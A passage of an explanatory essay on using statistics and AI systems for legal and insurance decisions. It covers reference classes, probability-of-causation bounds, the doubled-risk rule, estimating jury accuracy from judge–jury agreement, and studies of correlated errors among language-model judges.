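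A profile is most harmful when a court combines it with other evidence as if the generic ratio applied. Di Bello and colleagues discuss *United States v. Vue* (1994), in which two Hmong brothers in Minneapolis faced drug charges after someone sent a package of drugs to their address. According to law enforcement data, 95% of the city's smuggling cases involved people of Hmong ancestry, who made up 6% of the population. If the package alone made guilt 50% likely, the brothers' ancestry would appear to raise the probability to about 94%.

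Whether a detail is part of a profile depends on how someone uses it. If a witness saw a young man leave the burgled house, the fact that the defendant is a young man is case-specific evidence, because it connects him with a particular time and place. If the prosecutor argues only that young men commit more burglaries, the same fact is profiling. The same distinction applies to a missing receipt. A model might count it against the woman because claimants without receipts lie more often, or because she says she bought the camera last month from a shop that emails every customer a receipt. An insurer therefore can't make its system case-specific just by deleting a few columns from the data.

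The distinction also suggests a proper use for profile scores. Di Bello and colleagues suspect that profiles seem less objectionable in bail decisions partly because the judge is asking about any future offense. An insurer deciding which claims to investigate is likewise asking where fraud is more common. But when it decides whether to pay a particular claim, it needs evidence about that claim, which the score that prompted the investigation doesn't provide.

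### Which group does she belong to?

To give her a probability based on people like her, someone first has to decide who counts as like her. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. The same event belongs to many groups, and its probability may differ depending on which group is used.

Imagine 400 claims whose truth somebody has managed to establish, with 100 in each of four groups:

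| | Earlier claims | No earlier claims |
|---|---|---|
| No receipt | 90 fraudulent | 30 fraudulent |
| Receipt | 30 fraudulent | 10 fraudulent |

One system uses only receipts. It gives every claimant without a receipt a 60% probability of fraud, which matches the group's actual rate of 120 fraudulent claims out of 200. A second system uses only earlier claims and gives every claimant with no earlier claims a 20% probability, which also matches that group's rate. Both systems are perfectly calibrated, but if the woman has no receipt and has never claimed before, the first gives her 60% and the second gives her 20%. A system that used both details would give her 30%, and a further detail could change the figure again. With enough details, she would be the only person in her group, and there would be no frequency to report.

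*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains why more data of the same kind won't settle the disagreement. Data can measure how often something happens in a large enough group, but not one individual's probability. The cardiac-arrest models similarly disagreed about individual patients. According to *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), calibration doesn't help either. If the insurer knew the right group for each claimant, it could look up the fraud rate in that group and wouldn't need calibration for reassurance.

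*The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) concludes that an individual event has no single correct probability, because any prediction depends on how the model describes the event. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is therefore not really a problem. This may satisfy a statistician, who can report the description along with the number, but the insurer still has to pay or refuse, and probabilities of 60% and 20% lead to opposite decisions under the preponderance standard.

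Courts faced this problem with Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught smuggling heroin through New York's JFK Airport in 1991. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, which nobody had measured. A judge estimated the amount from the quantities seized from other Nigerian couriers at the airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector, but nobody proposed basing the estimate on how much other toll collectors had smuggled. An appeals court rejected the estimate because it wanted evidence specific to Shonubi.

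Chiao replies that every inference involves choosing a group, so if that choice disqualified evidence, courts could infer nothing. Even a witness's reliability depends on whether one counts all witnesses or only those who saw a stranger at night. He is right that the problem isn't unique to algorithms, but some conclusions depend less on the choice of group than others. A billion-to-one DNA match remains strong evidence under many different assumptions about who might have left the sample, whereas adding or removing a column moves the woman's fraud score from one side of 50% to the other.

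### From a probability to a decision

Even when people agree on a probability, they still have to decide what to do with it. Casey and Niblett argue in *Problems with Probability* that the right decision depends on what the AI system has predicted. In their example, a cyclist swerves to avoid a speeding car and sues a delivery company for $1 million. Software reads a blurred license plate and gives an 80% probability that the car belonged to one of the company's drivers. This prediction is about a fact, so it has a correct answer even if nobody ever learns it.

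For predictions of fact, Casey and Niblett would keep the usual rule and treat anything above 50% as established. They compare it to guessing the color of balls drawn from an urn that holds 80 black and 20 white. Someone who always guesses black will be wrong 20% of the time. Someone who guesses black 80 times and white 20 times, to match the proportions, can expect about 64 of the black guesses and 4 of the white ones to be right, for an error rate of 32%. (Casey and Niblett give 28%, an arithmetic slip.) But the urn makes the problem look easier than it is, because the guesser knows what is in it. The rule also minimizes the number of mistakes, which is the right aim only if wrongly accepting a fact is as bad as wrongly rejecting one.

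Now suppose everyone agrees on who was driving, but the company says the driver was an independent contractor. Another system compares the case with past judgments and predicts with 80% probability that a court would call him an employee. According to Casey and Niblett, this means courts would call the driver an employee in about 80 of 100 such cases. If judges treated an 80% prediction as enough to decide the case, they would call him an employee in all 100, changing the outcome of about 20.

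The effect on settlements would be larger, since most civil cases never reach judgment. With an 80% chance of winning $1 million, the cyclist would probably settle for about $800,000. If she knew an 80% estimate guaranteed a win, she could hold out for nearly the full amount, while a plaintiff with a 20% chance would get nothing. Plaintiffs at 49% and 51% now settle for similar sums, but the difference between them would become the whole value of the claim. The parties would then argue over which model the court should use, since two reasonable models can easily differ by two points.

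Casey and Niblett consider three alternatives:

- **Paying in proportion:** The court awards 80% of the damages for an 80% chance. Defendants with only a 2% chance of losing would then always pay something.
- **Deciding by lot:** The court holds 80 out of 100 such defendants liable, chosen at random. Settlements would stay much as they are, but identical cases would end differently for no reason.
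- **Automating only the easy cases:** The system decides when the probability is below 5% or above 95%, and a human judge decides the rest. This changes the least, but it also does less to reduce the backlog, and someone has to choose the cutoffs.

Automating only the easy cases requires a system that can abstain on the others. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested whether AI systems would abstain when asked which legal authority a court had relied on, if the right one wasn't among the options. Most language models picked one anyway, some in more than four out of five such cases. The most cautious of the specialized decision models did so in fewer than one in three. The study describes calibrated probabilities as "a dial" for adjusting a system's caution, but users still have to decide how cautious it should be.

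The line between predicting facts and predicting outcomes is less clear for the insurer than for the cyclist. The insurer's fraud score seems to predict a fact, whether the woman lied. But if developers trained the system on past files, it learned from what the insurer's staff had labeled as fraud, including in files like hers where nobody knew the truth. A score of 80% may then mean only that the staff would have called 80 out of 100 such claims fraudulent. If so, the insurer would be wrong to treat the score as evidence that she probably lied.

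## Can data show that a cause produced one person's harm?

Insurers also have to decide what caused a harm, which even a perfect recording can't show. Suppose a man who handled a solvent in a factory for ten years now has kidney disease and asks the factory's insurer for compensation. He and the insurer agree that he handled the solvent and that he is ill, but they disagree about whether he would have stayed healthy in another job. Suppose also that the insurer has an enormous study, better than any it could really get, showing that 30% of workers who handle the solvent develop the disease, compared with 20% of otherwise similar workers who don't.

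### Before and after the aspirin

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, use an example to explain why trial data don't answer this question. Ann has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. In a large trial, 30% of people who took it recovered, compared with 12% of those who didn't, so she has a good reason to take it. She does, and her headache goes away, but the trial can't show whether the aspirin cured her. We know that she took it and recovered, but not how she would have felt without it, because nobody can observe the same person both taking it and not taking it on the same occasion. A larger trial would have the same gap, because it would also show only one outcome for each participant.

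The disputed quantity is the probability of causation, which is the probability that a person who was exposed and harmed would not have been harmed without the exposure. The table shows two imaginary workforces of 1,000 people that both fit the solvent study perfectly.

| Type of worker | Workforce A | Workforce B |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the disease with or without the solvent | 200 | 0 |
| Gets it only with the solvent | 100 | 300 |
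| Gets it only without the solvent | 0 | 200 |
| Stays healthy either way | 700 | 500 |

In either workforce, 300 people fall ill if everyone handles the solvent and 200 fall ill if nobody does. But the solvent causes only 100 of the 300 cases in Workforce A, while it causes all 300 in Workforce B. The probability of causation is therefore one third in Workforce A and 100% in Workforce B.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how far the data can narrow the answer. Call the risk with exposure r1 and the risk without it r0. If the exposed and unexposed groups are alike in other respects, and exposure doesn't lower the overall risk, then:

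(r1 − r0) / r1 ≤ probability of causation ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − r0) / r1

The lower bound holds because exposure raises the share of people who fall ill by r1 − r0, so it must have harmed at least that share. If it also protected some people, it must have harmed more. The upper bound holds because exposure can only have harmed people who would have been healthy without it, and they make up 1 − r0 of the population.

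For the solvent, the lower bound is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third. The other formula gives 0.80 / 0.30, which is more than 1, so the upper bound is 1. Because this range includes values below and above one half, even perfect data about the population can't show whether the man's claim is more likely than not to be true. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove that bounds of this kind are sharp for any number of exposure levels and outcomes, meaning that the same data can't justify a narrower range.

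An extra assumption can determine the probability of causation. If the solvent never prevents the disease in anyone, Workforce B is impossible and the probability is exactly one third. This assumption is more plausible for an industrial solvent than for a medicine, which might prevent heart attacks in some patients and trigger them in others. Data can sometimes refute the assumption, but the table shows why this study can't confirm it.

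Some data do settle the matter. If nobody developed the disease without the solvent, r0 would be zero and the lower bound would be 100%. Asbestosis, a lung disease that only asbestos causes, is an example. Data can also settle the matter against the man. If 90% of exposed workers and 60% of unexposed workers fell ill, the probability of causation would be between 33% and 44%, and he would lose on the data alone.

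### Choosing the comparison

The solvent study compared workers who were otherwise alike, but real studies often can't do this. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual for American judges, describes an imaginary study in which drinkers get emphysema twice as often as nondrinkers. But drinkers and nondrinkers have the same rate among smokers, and about the same rate among nonsmokers. Drinkers get more emphysema only because more of them smoke. This is called confounding, and a court that overlooked it would blame drinking for emphysema caused by smoking.

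People's own choices can also be informative. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over Mr. A, who chose to take a drug and then died. In an experiment that assigned the drug at random, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 died without it. Those figures alone give a lower bound of only 12.5% on the probability that the drug caused his death. But the lawyers also have records of 2,000 patients who decided for themselves. Among these patients, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who didn't.

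According to the experiment, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The records show 28 deaths among those who avoided it. So nobody who took the drug would have died without it, and the drug must have killed Mr. A. But a very small change in the data would undo this result. If the experiment had found 15 deaths in 1,000 without the drug instead of 14, the probability that the drug killed Mr. A could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

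Someone also has to decide what "without the exposure" means. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) gives the example of governments that sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. A company could argue that smokers die young and so save the health service money. Courts have usually refused to hear this defense. They compare the real world with an imaginary one in which people live just as long but are healthier because they smoke less. The choice of comparison is a matter of policy and can't be settled with data.

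### The doubled-risk rule

Courts that hear claims about toxic exposure often ask whether the exposure at least doubled the risk. Doubling matters because the formula's lower bound is above 50% whenever r1 is more than twice r0. A person whose risk more than doubled has therefore met the preponderance standard if the groups were comparable. A federal court in California reasoned this way in *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about a swine flu vaccine and a nerve disorder. The case is listed in *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* on Schachtman Law, a defense-side lawyer's blog. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) reports that another California court required a doubled risk in 2004, in lawsuits over silicone breast implants. Some national insurance schemes also use the rule to decide whether a cancer is work-related.

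The rule is at its most useful in the French litigation over benfluorex, a diabetes drug that many people took to lose weight. One study of more than a million diabetic patients found that those taking the drug were hospitalized for heart valve disease 3.1 times as often as the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 4.0. A ratio of 3.1 gives a lower bound of 68%, and even 2.4 gives 58%. If the researchers dealt adequately with confounding, a typical patient who took the drug and developed the disease could win on these figures. Dawid and his co-authors call the study's adjustments relatively crude, so that condition may not be met.

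A ratio above 2 can therefore be enough, but problems arise when courts also require one. The solvent raises the risk by a factor of only 1.5, so the man would lose under that rule, even though the probability that it caused his disease could be anywhere from one third to 100%.

Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, says that one of the most common errors expert witnesses make is to calculate the fraction of cases in excess of the normal number and present it as the probability of causation. He says court precedents and legislation have adopted the error. With the epidemiologist James Robins, he also showed that this fraction can be far from the probability of causation when an exposure brings forward a disease that people would have gotten anyway.

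*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two pairs of twins. One twin in each pair is exposed. In the first pair, the exposed twin dies early because of the exposure, and the other dies later but before the study ends. Both twins in the second pair survive. When the study ends, one exposed person and one unexposed person have died, so the exposure seems to have had no effect, even though it hastened the only death among the exposed.

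Courts count a harm as caused if it would otherwise have happened later, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*. But damages should depend on how much sooner it happened, since losing thirty years of health is worse than losing one. Green and colleagues warn that for most chronic diseases of adulthood, studies can't distinguish cases that were hastened from cases that would never otherwise have occurred.

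Schachtman Law replies that these objections are only possibilities, which the claimant has the burden of proving. If there is serious evidence that an exposure affects some people much more than others, researchers can study the relevant subgroup, and its relative risk is then the one that matters. This is a fair answer to part of the criticism. Green and colleagues quote a calculation that a 1.5-fold average risk could consist of a fivefold risk for 10% of people and a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else. The lower bound for the man would be 80% if he could show that he was in the first group, and about 9% if he was in the second.

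The reply about the burden of proof is right about who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't make the probability of causation low. Broadbent, in *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation*, argues that a ratio above 2 isn't necessary to prove causation except under restrictive biological assumptions. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, similarly concludes that a ratio below 2 doesn't disprove causation, though a ratio above 2 can prove it if the claimant is typical of the people studied and no other evidence points against it.

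Some American courts require a doubled risk, while others let a claimant with a lower risk ratio add evidence about himself. Green and colleagues explain how that could work if genes cause half of the cases that occur without exposure. Assuming that the solvent never protects anyone, 200 of the 300 ill workers would have been ill anyway, 100 of them because of their genes. If a test rules out a genetic cause for the man, he is one of the remaining 200, and the solvent harmed 100 of those. The probability that the solvent caused his illness rises from one third to one half, so a ratio slightly above 1.5 would be enough for him to win. The method works only if doctors know most of the competing causes, which they don't for most birth defects.

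### Paying for part of the harm

A threshold at 50% treats similar companies very differently. If each ill worker has lost $90,000, the solvent's manufacturer pays nothing at a risk ratio of 1.5, even though the solvent made at least 100 of the 300 workers ill. If the ratio is 2.1 and 420 exposed workers fall ill, the manufacturer has to pay all 420, a total of $37.8 million, although as many as 200 of them might have fallen ill anyway.

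Under proportional liability, the manufacturer would pay each worker's losses multiplied by the probability of causation. At a ratio of 1.5, and assuming that the solvent never protects anyone, each of the 300 would receive $30,000. The $9 million total equals the losses from the 100 cases that the solvent caused, which gives the manufacturer a reason to make the solvent safer. But the 100 people it harmed would get only a third of what they lost, and the other 200 would get money for a disease they would have had anyway. Judge Richard Posner has advocated proportional damages, for instance in *Doll v. Brown* (1996). As of 2011, courts had not adopted such a rule for toxic substances, according to Green and colleagues.

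The rule also needs a single probability, which the data don't supply. Without the assumption about protection, the manufacturer's fair total could be anywhere from $9 million to $27 million. A court could charge only the lower bound, which would never exceed the harm the solvent did to these workers, provided the study was free of confounding. Any harm above that amount would go uncompensated.

Proportional liability is harder still when two causes combine. Green and colleagues report that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, and that together they multiply it by 50 or more. Suppose a smoker who also worked with asbestos has 50 times the normal risk. Without smoking, his risk would have been 5 times normal, so the probability that he would have escaped cancer is at least 90%. Without asbestos, it is at least 80%. These add up to 170%, more than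 100%, because many such cancers needed both causes. But if the tobacco company and the asbestos company each paid in proportion to these probabilities, he would collect 170% of his losses. A court would need a further rule for dividing responsibility between them.

### A range or a single figure?

Now the insurer asks an AI system whether the solvent caused the man's disease. The system could answer "33%", but that figure depends on the assumption that the solvent never protects anyone, and a different assumption gives a very different figure. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026), which studies smoking and asbestos, reports ranges and also uses maximum entropy, which picks the most evenly spread probabilities consistent with the data. In its simplest form, applied to the solvent study, that method treats whether a worker would get the disease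 with the solvent as independent of whether he would get it without the solvent, which gives a probability of causation of 80%.

That assumption is hard to believe, because a man with weak kidneys would be more likely to fall ill either way. Still, two systems could read the same perfect study and report 33% and 80%, and no future discovery about the man would show which was right. A tester could at least check whether a system's range follows from the study's figures and the system's stated assumptions.

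A proper answer would therefore give the range of one third to 100%, along with the assumptions behind it, which are that the groups are comparable and the man is typical of them. It would also include the fact that the figure is one third if the solvent never prevents the disease. It could list evidence that would help the insurer narrow the range, such as a genetic test. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of how a cause works can narrow the range.

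The insurer has to pay or refuse, and a range is sometimes enough to decide, as in the benfluorex study, where the whole range lies above 50%. When the range includes 50% and there is no other evidence, the man loses because he has the burden of proof. The system should report this as the result of a legal rule about who bears the uncertainty, not as a medical finding that the solvent didn't cause the disease.

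### Language models and individual causes

*Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a similar question, whether a drug caused a particular patient's symptoms. The researchers gave models from OpenAI and Google 55 reports from an American database of side effects. The models sorted 337 drug-symptom pairs into the World Health Organization's categories, which include "certain," "probable," "possible" and "unlikely." Three experts had judged the same pairs, and the researchers scored the models against the experts' majority view. The scores measure agreement with experts because nobody knows what would have happened to these patients without the drugs.

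The best setup agreed with the experts 80% of the time and the worst 58%. The experts rated 61% of the pairs "unlikely," so a program that always gave that answer would have done slightly better than the worst setup. The best setup had F1 scores of at least 0.79 for "certain," "probable" and "unlikely," but only 0.29 for "possible." An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a category's members that are correctly identified with the share of that category's labels that are correct. The low score for "possible" is a serious weakness in an adviser, because "possible" is the honest answer in many disputes.

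The "certain" category requires evidence of a positive rechallenge, meaning that the symptoms came back when the patient took the drug again. Rechallenge is the closest anyone can come to seeing the same person with and without an exposure, though the patient may have changed between the two observations. Only 0.4% of the database's reports for 2024 had such evidence. Rechallenge is impossible after a death, and it would be unethical with a suspected cause of cancer.

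Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, asked models to name the drug most likely to be responsible in 50 reports. In the 45 reports where experts named at least one suspect, the models picked one of the experts' suspects 87% to 92% of the time. Pharmacy students matched the experts in 87% of these cases, and the original reports did in 78%. But the experts had named two or more suspects in 28 of the 45 cases, so a model's answer could count as a match even when the experts had not singled out one drug.

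Models seem to have particular trouble with competing causes, and the answer to the counterfactual question depends on them. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (2026) had small models fill in a standard questionnaire about side effects. One model agreed with human assessors more than 90% of the time on several factual items, but its agreement was lowest on whether something else could have caused the symptoms. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which uses simulated data with known causes, reports that models often wrongly treat a cause as necessary when another could have produced the same result.

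A related mistake is to pick a cause because it concerns the right subject. In *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model matched news articles to sudden moves in prediction markets. It attributed a sharp drop in one market about the cryptocurrency Ethereum to an article reporting that Ethereum's price was flat. It often reused the same article to explain moves in other Ethereum markets, regardless of direction. An insurer's model could similarly attribute a person's harm to a solvent because the file mentions it on every page.

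How someone asks the question may also affect how cautiously a model answers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gave four leading models six scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence didn't justify a causal claim. Each scenario had an academic and a practical version, and after the practical one the researchers asked the model to check its answer. The study's subtitle, "Context-Dependent Suppression and Recovery," suggests that the models were less cautious in the practical version and became more cautious after checking. An insurer that asks only whether to pay the man may therefore get a less cautious answer than one that also asks the model to check whether the evidence supports its answer.

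## What does agreement among judges or models reveal about accuracy?

Suppose an insurer checks one AI system's judgments of 1,000 claims against those of another company's system, and the two agree on 950. The insurer can count those agreements without ever finding out which claimants lied. Both systems may usually be right, but they could also agree because they make the same mistakes.

### The accuracy of juries

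Statisticians have tried to estimate accuracy from agreement in criminal trials, where the truth is usually just as hard to confirm. In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, Spencer (2006) estimated what share of a set of verdicts was correct without knowing whether any particular verdict was. He needed only a second opinion on each case, which could also be wrong.

His second opinions came from judges. The National Center for State Courts had collected data on 290 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Washington, D.C., the Bronx and the Phoenix area. For each trial, the judge reported the verdict he or she would have reached without a jury.

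| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Judge would have convicted | 17.6% | 64.1% |

The judge and jury agreed in 77% of the trials. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel had found 80% agreement in a study of more than 3,500 trials in the 1950s. Judges and juries would often agree by chance, because both convict most defendants. If each had convicted at its usual rate but picked the defendants at random, they would still have agreed 62% of the time.

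Disagreements alone set an upper limit on accuracy, as Spencer (2007) explains in *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*. Whenever a judge and jury disagree, one of them is wrong. They disagreed in 23% of the trials, so the less accurate of the two was wrong in at least half of those, or 11.5% of all trials, and right in at most 88.5%.

A better estimate also allows for trials in which both were wrong. Suppose the judge and the jury are each right with probability p, and a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely. They are then both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate a is the sum of the two:

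a = p² + (1 − p)²

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)². Taking the positive square root and solving for p gives:

p = 0.5 × (1 + √(2a − 1))

For an agreement rate of 77%, the square root is about 0.73 and p is 87%. For Kalven and Zeisel's trials, p is 89%.

One of the formula's three assumptions is that judges and juries are right more than half the time. This assumption is necessary because the negative square root fits the data equally well. A judge and jury who were each right only 13% of the time would also agree in 77% of trials.

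It also assumes that judges and juries are equally accurate. Spencer thinks judges are probably somewhat better, since they know the law and sometimes see evidence that the jury doesn't. If judges are 10 percentage points more accurate than juries, the estimate for juries falls to 82%.

The third assumption, that the judge and jury make mistakes independently, is the hardest to believe. They heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar could have fooled both. Shared mistakes raise the agreement rate and make both look more accurate. Spencer therefore treats 87% as an optimistic figure, whether "correct" means factually true or justified by the evidence. He also warns against applying it to other trials, because these 290 were not a random sample.

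### Wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals

The formula doesn't show how many of the jury's mistakes were convictions of innocent people. To estimate that, Spencer used a latent class model, which assumes that every defendant belongs to one of two hidden groups. The statistician hopes these groups are the guilty and the innocent. A computer then searches for the group sizes and error rates that make the observed verdicts most probable.

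The verdicts alone don't contain enough information to estimate accuracy. There are five unknowns: the share of defendants who are guilty, and two error rates each for the judge and the jury. The table of verdicts has four percentages, but they must add up to 100%, so only three are independent. Spencer got more information from the judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence, which were available for 271 of the trials. He assumed that for defendants in the same hidden group, with the same evidence ratings, knowing the judge's verdict doesn't help predict the jury's.

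These are the estimates from his preferred model, with standard errors in parentheses. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from sample to sample.

| | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of innocent defendants convicted | 25% (7) | 37% (9) |
| Share of guilty defendants acquitted | 14% (3) | 2% (2) |
| Wrongful convictions per 100 trials | 7.1 (2.4) | 10.5 (3.7) |
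| Wrongful acquittals per 100 trials | 9.8 (2.8) | 1.3 (1.4) |
| Share of verdicts that were correct | 83% (3) | 88% (4) |

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By these estimates, juries acquitted only about 1.4 guilty defendants for every innocent one they convicted, and judges would have acquitted far fewer.

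But the estimates are fragile. In five trials, jurors convicted despite rating the evidence as weak. Without those trials, the estimated share of innocent defendants convicted by juries falls from 25% to 17%. A simpler version of the model gives 6%, though Spencer rejected that version because it fitted the data significantly worse. The statisticians Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair had earlier applied a different latent class model to burglary and car theft trials from Kalven and Zeisel's study. They estimated that the judges would have convicted no innocent defendants, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

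### Checking the models against known answers

Even a model that fits well may identify the wrong two groups. Its groups explain why the verdicts agree, but they may not match guilt and innocence. Spencer's later paper, *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (2008), compared such models with the truth in two cases where researchers knew it.

The first involved 666 people who took three tests for hearing loss. The latent class estimates came from the test results alone, while the actual error rates came from comparing those results with a definitive diagnosis.

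| Test | False alarms, estimated | False alarms, actual | Missed cases, estimated | Missed cases, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 40% | 16% | 34% |
| 2 | 13% | 36% | 24% | 38% |
| 3 | 31% | 54% | 10% | 25% |

The model made every test look better than it was. Spencer, building on work by John Uebersax, explains why this tends to happen. In the model, the first test flagged 13% of people in the hidden "healthy" group and 84% of those in the hidden "impaired" group. If the hidden groups don't match the truth, people with normal hearing are a mixture of both groups. The test must then flag between 13% and 84% of them, so the model's 13% is the lowest possible figure. The argument assumes that once you know someone's hidden group, knowing their true hearing status wouldn't help you predict their test results.

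In the second case, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade. The latent class model estimated that the first question missed 2% of those who had received a D or an F, but university records showed that it missed 26%. The estimate was probably too low because graduates who hid a bad grade in one answer hid it in all three, and the model treated their matching denials as independent confirmations.

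For the jury trials, Spencer concludes that the juries' estimated error rates are probably too low, if anything. He is less sure about the judges, whose estimated 37% rate of convicting innocent defendants could be too high or too low.

### What shared mistakes do to the formula

With 95% agreement, the insurer's two systems look better than any jury. Spencer's formula gives each of them an accuracy of 97%. But suppose they agree more often than two equally accurate systems with independent mistakes would. Spencer's more general formula subtracts this excess from the agreement rate before taking the square root:

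p = 0.5 × (1 + √(2 × (a − excess) − 1))

| Excess agreement | Accuracy of each system if they agree on 95% of claims |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 10 points | 92% |
| 20 points | 85% |
| 30 points | 77% |
| 40 points | 66% |

If shared mistakes account for 30 points of excess agreement, the systems are wrong together on about 20% of the claims, compared with about 5% for two independent systems with the same 77% accuracy. Every row of the table produces the same 950 agreements, so the insurer can't use them to tell which row applies. If it assumes nothing about how the mistakes are related, the systems' average accuracy could be anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5%.

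### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure shared mistakes only on questions with known answers, or where they accept people's judgments as the answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

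The problem also appears in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

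Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. Three of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, came from different companies. On one dataset they were correct about 92% of the time, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means that one judge's mistakes don't help predict another's and 1 means that they always make the same ones.

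A second dataset, about safety, provides a check on Spencer's formula. The same three judges matched its labels only 71% of the time, and the correlation was 0.60. These figures imply that any two of the judges agreed on about 84% of the pairs. Someone who knew only the agreement rate would estimate their accuracy at 91%, about 20 points too high. A majority vote wouldn't have helped, since it was right only 68% of the time.

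Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Independent judges with the same error rates would almost never all have been wrong, but these nine were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Kohli converts the average correlation r between n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

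n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 provide about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation can never raise the figure above 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tried 32 judges on similar tasks and got the equivalent of about two. This doesn't mean that any two judges could replace the panel.

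Kohli also tried weighting the judges by their accuracy and using the Dawid-Skene method, a latent class model that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Choosing models from different families may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain this with a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates e1 and e2, and their errors have a correlation of r, then:

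both wrong = e1 × e2 + r × √(e1 × (1 − e1) × e2 × (1 − e2))

Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, they would both accept 6%. Pairing less similar models lowers the correlation, but the benefit can disappear if the new model makes more mistakes. In tests that read models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the same activity, that share rose slightly.

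In the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Evaluators can detect some of these shared mistakes without an answer key by looking for contradictions. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, they must both have made a mistake. But if both reject the true statement and accept the false one, their answers are consistent, so a check for contradictions would miss the mistake.

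### When agreement is still useful

Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy. In Kohli's experiment, the panel was right on 72% of all items but 91% of those where the nine judges were unanimous. An insurer could reasonably look first at the claims on which its systems disagree, but it shouldn't treat the rest as settled.

Unanimity is weaker evidence of accuracy when the questions are harder. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each of many medical questions. Between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong on three standard tests, compared with 79% on a test meant for experts.

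In the same study, the researchers exposed some of these mistakes by adding evidence against the unanimous answer and asking again. The majority changed its answer in 14% to 27% of the cases where it had been wrong, compared with 3% to 6% of those where it had been right. Merely telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 answers tested. But most of the wrong answers stayed the same even after the contrary evidence was added, so an answer that doesn't change could still be wrong.

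Asking one model the same question repeatedly is a weaker check, because every answer comes from the same source. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions and concluded that a model's consistency can't serve as a confidence score by itself. In one set of science results, 48% of the highly consistent answers were wrong.

Agreement seems to work best for choosing among many possible answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and a group of different models helped pick one. On a difficult mathematics competition, their consensus chose a correct solution 57% of the time, compared with 37% for the solution the first model reached most often. Competition problems have many possible wrong answers, so models that make unrelated mistakes usually give different ones. But the question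 of whether a claim is fraudulent has only two possible answers, so two systems that are both wrong about it will always agree.

### Scoring a report by how well it predicts another

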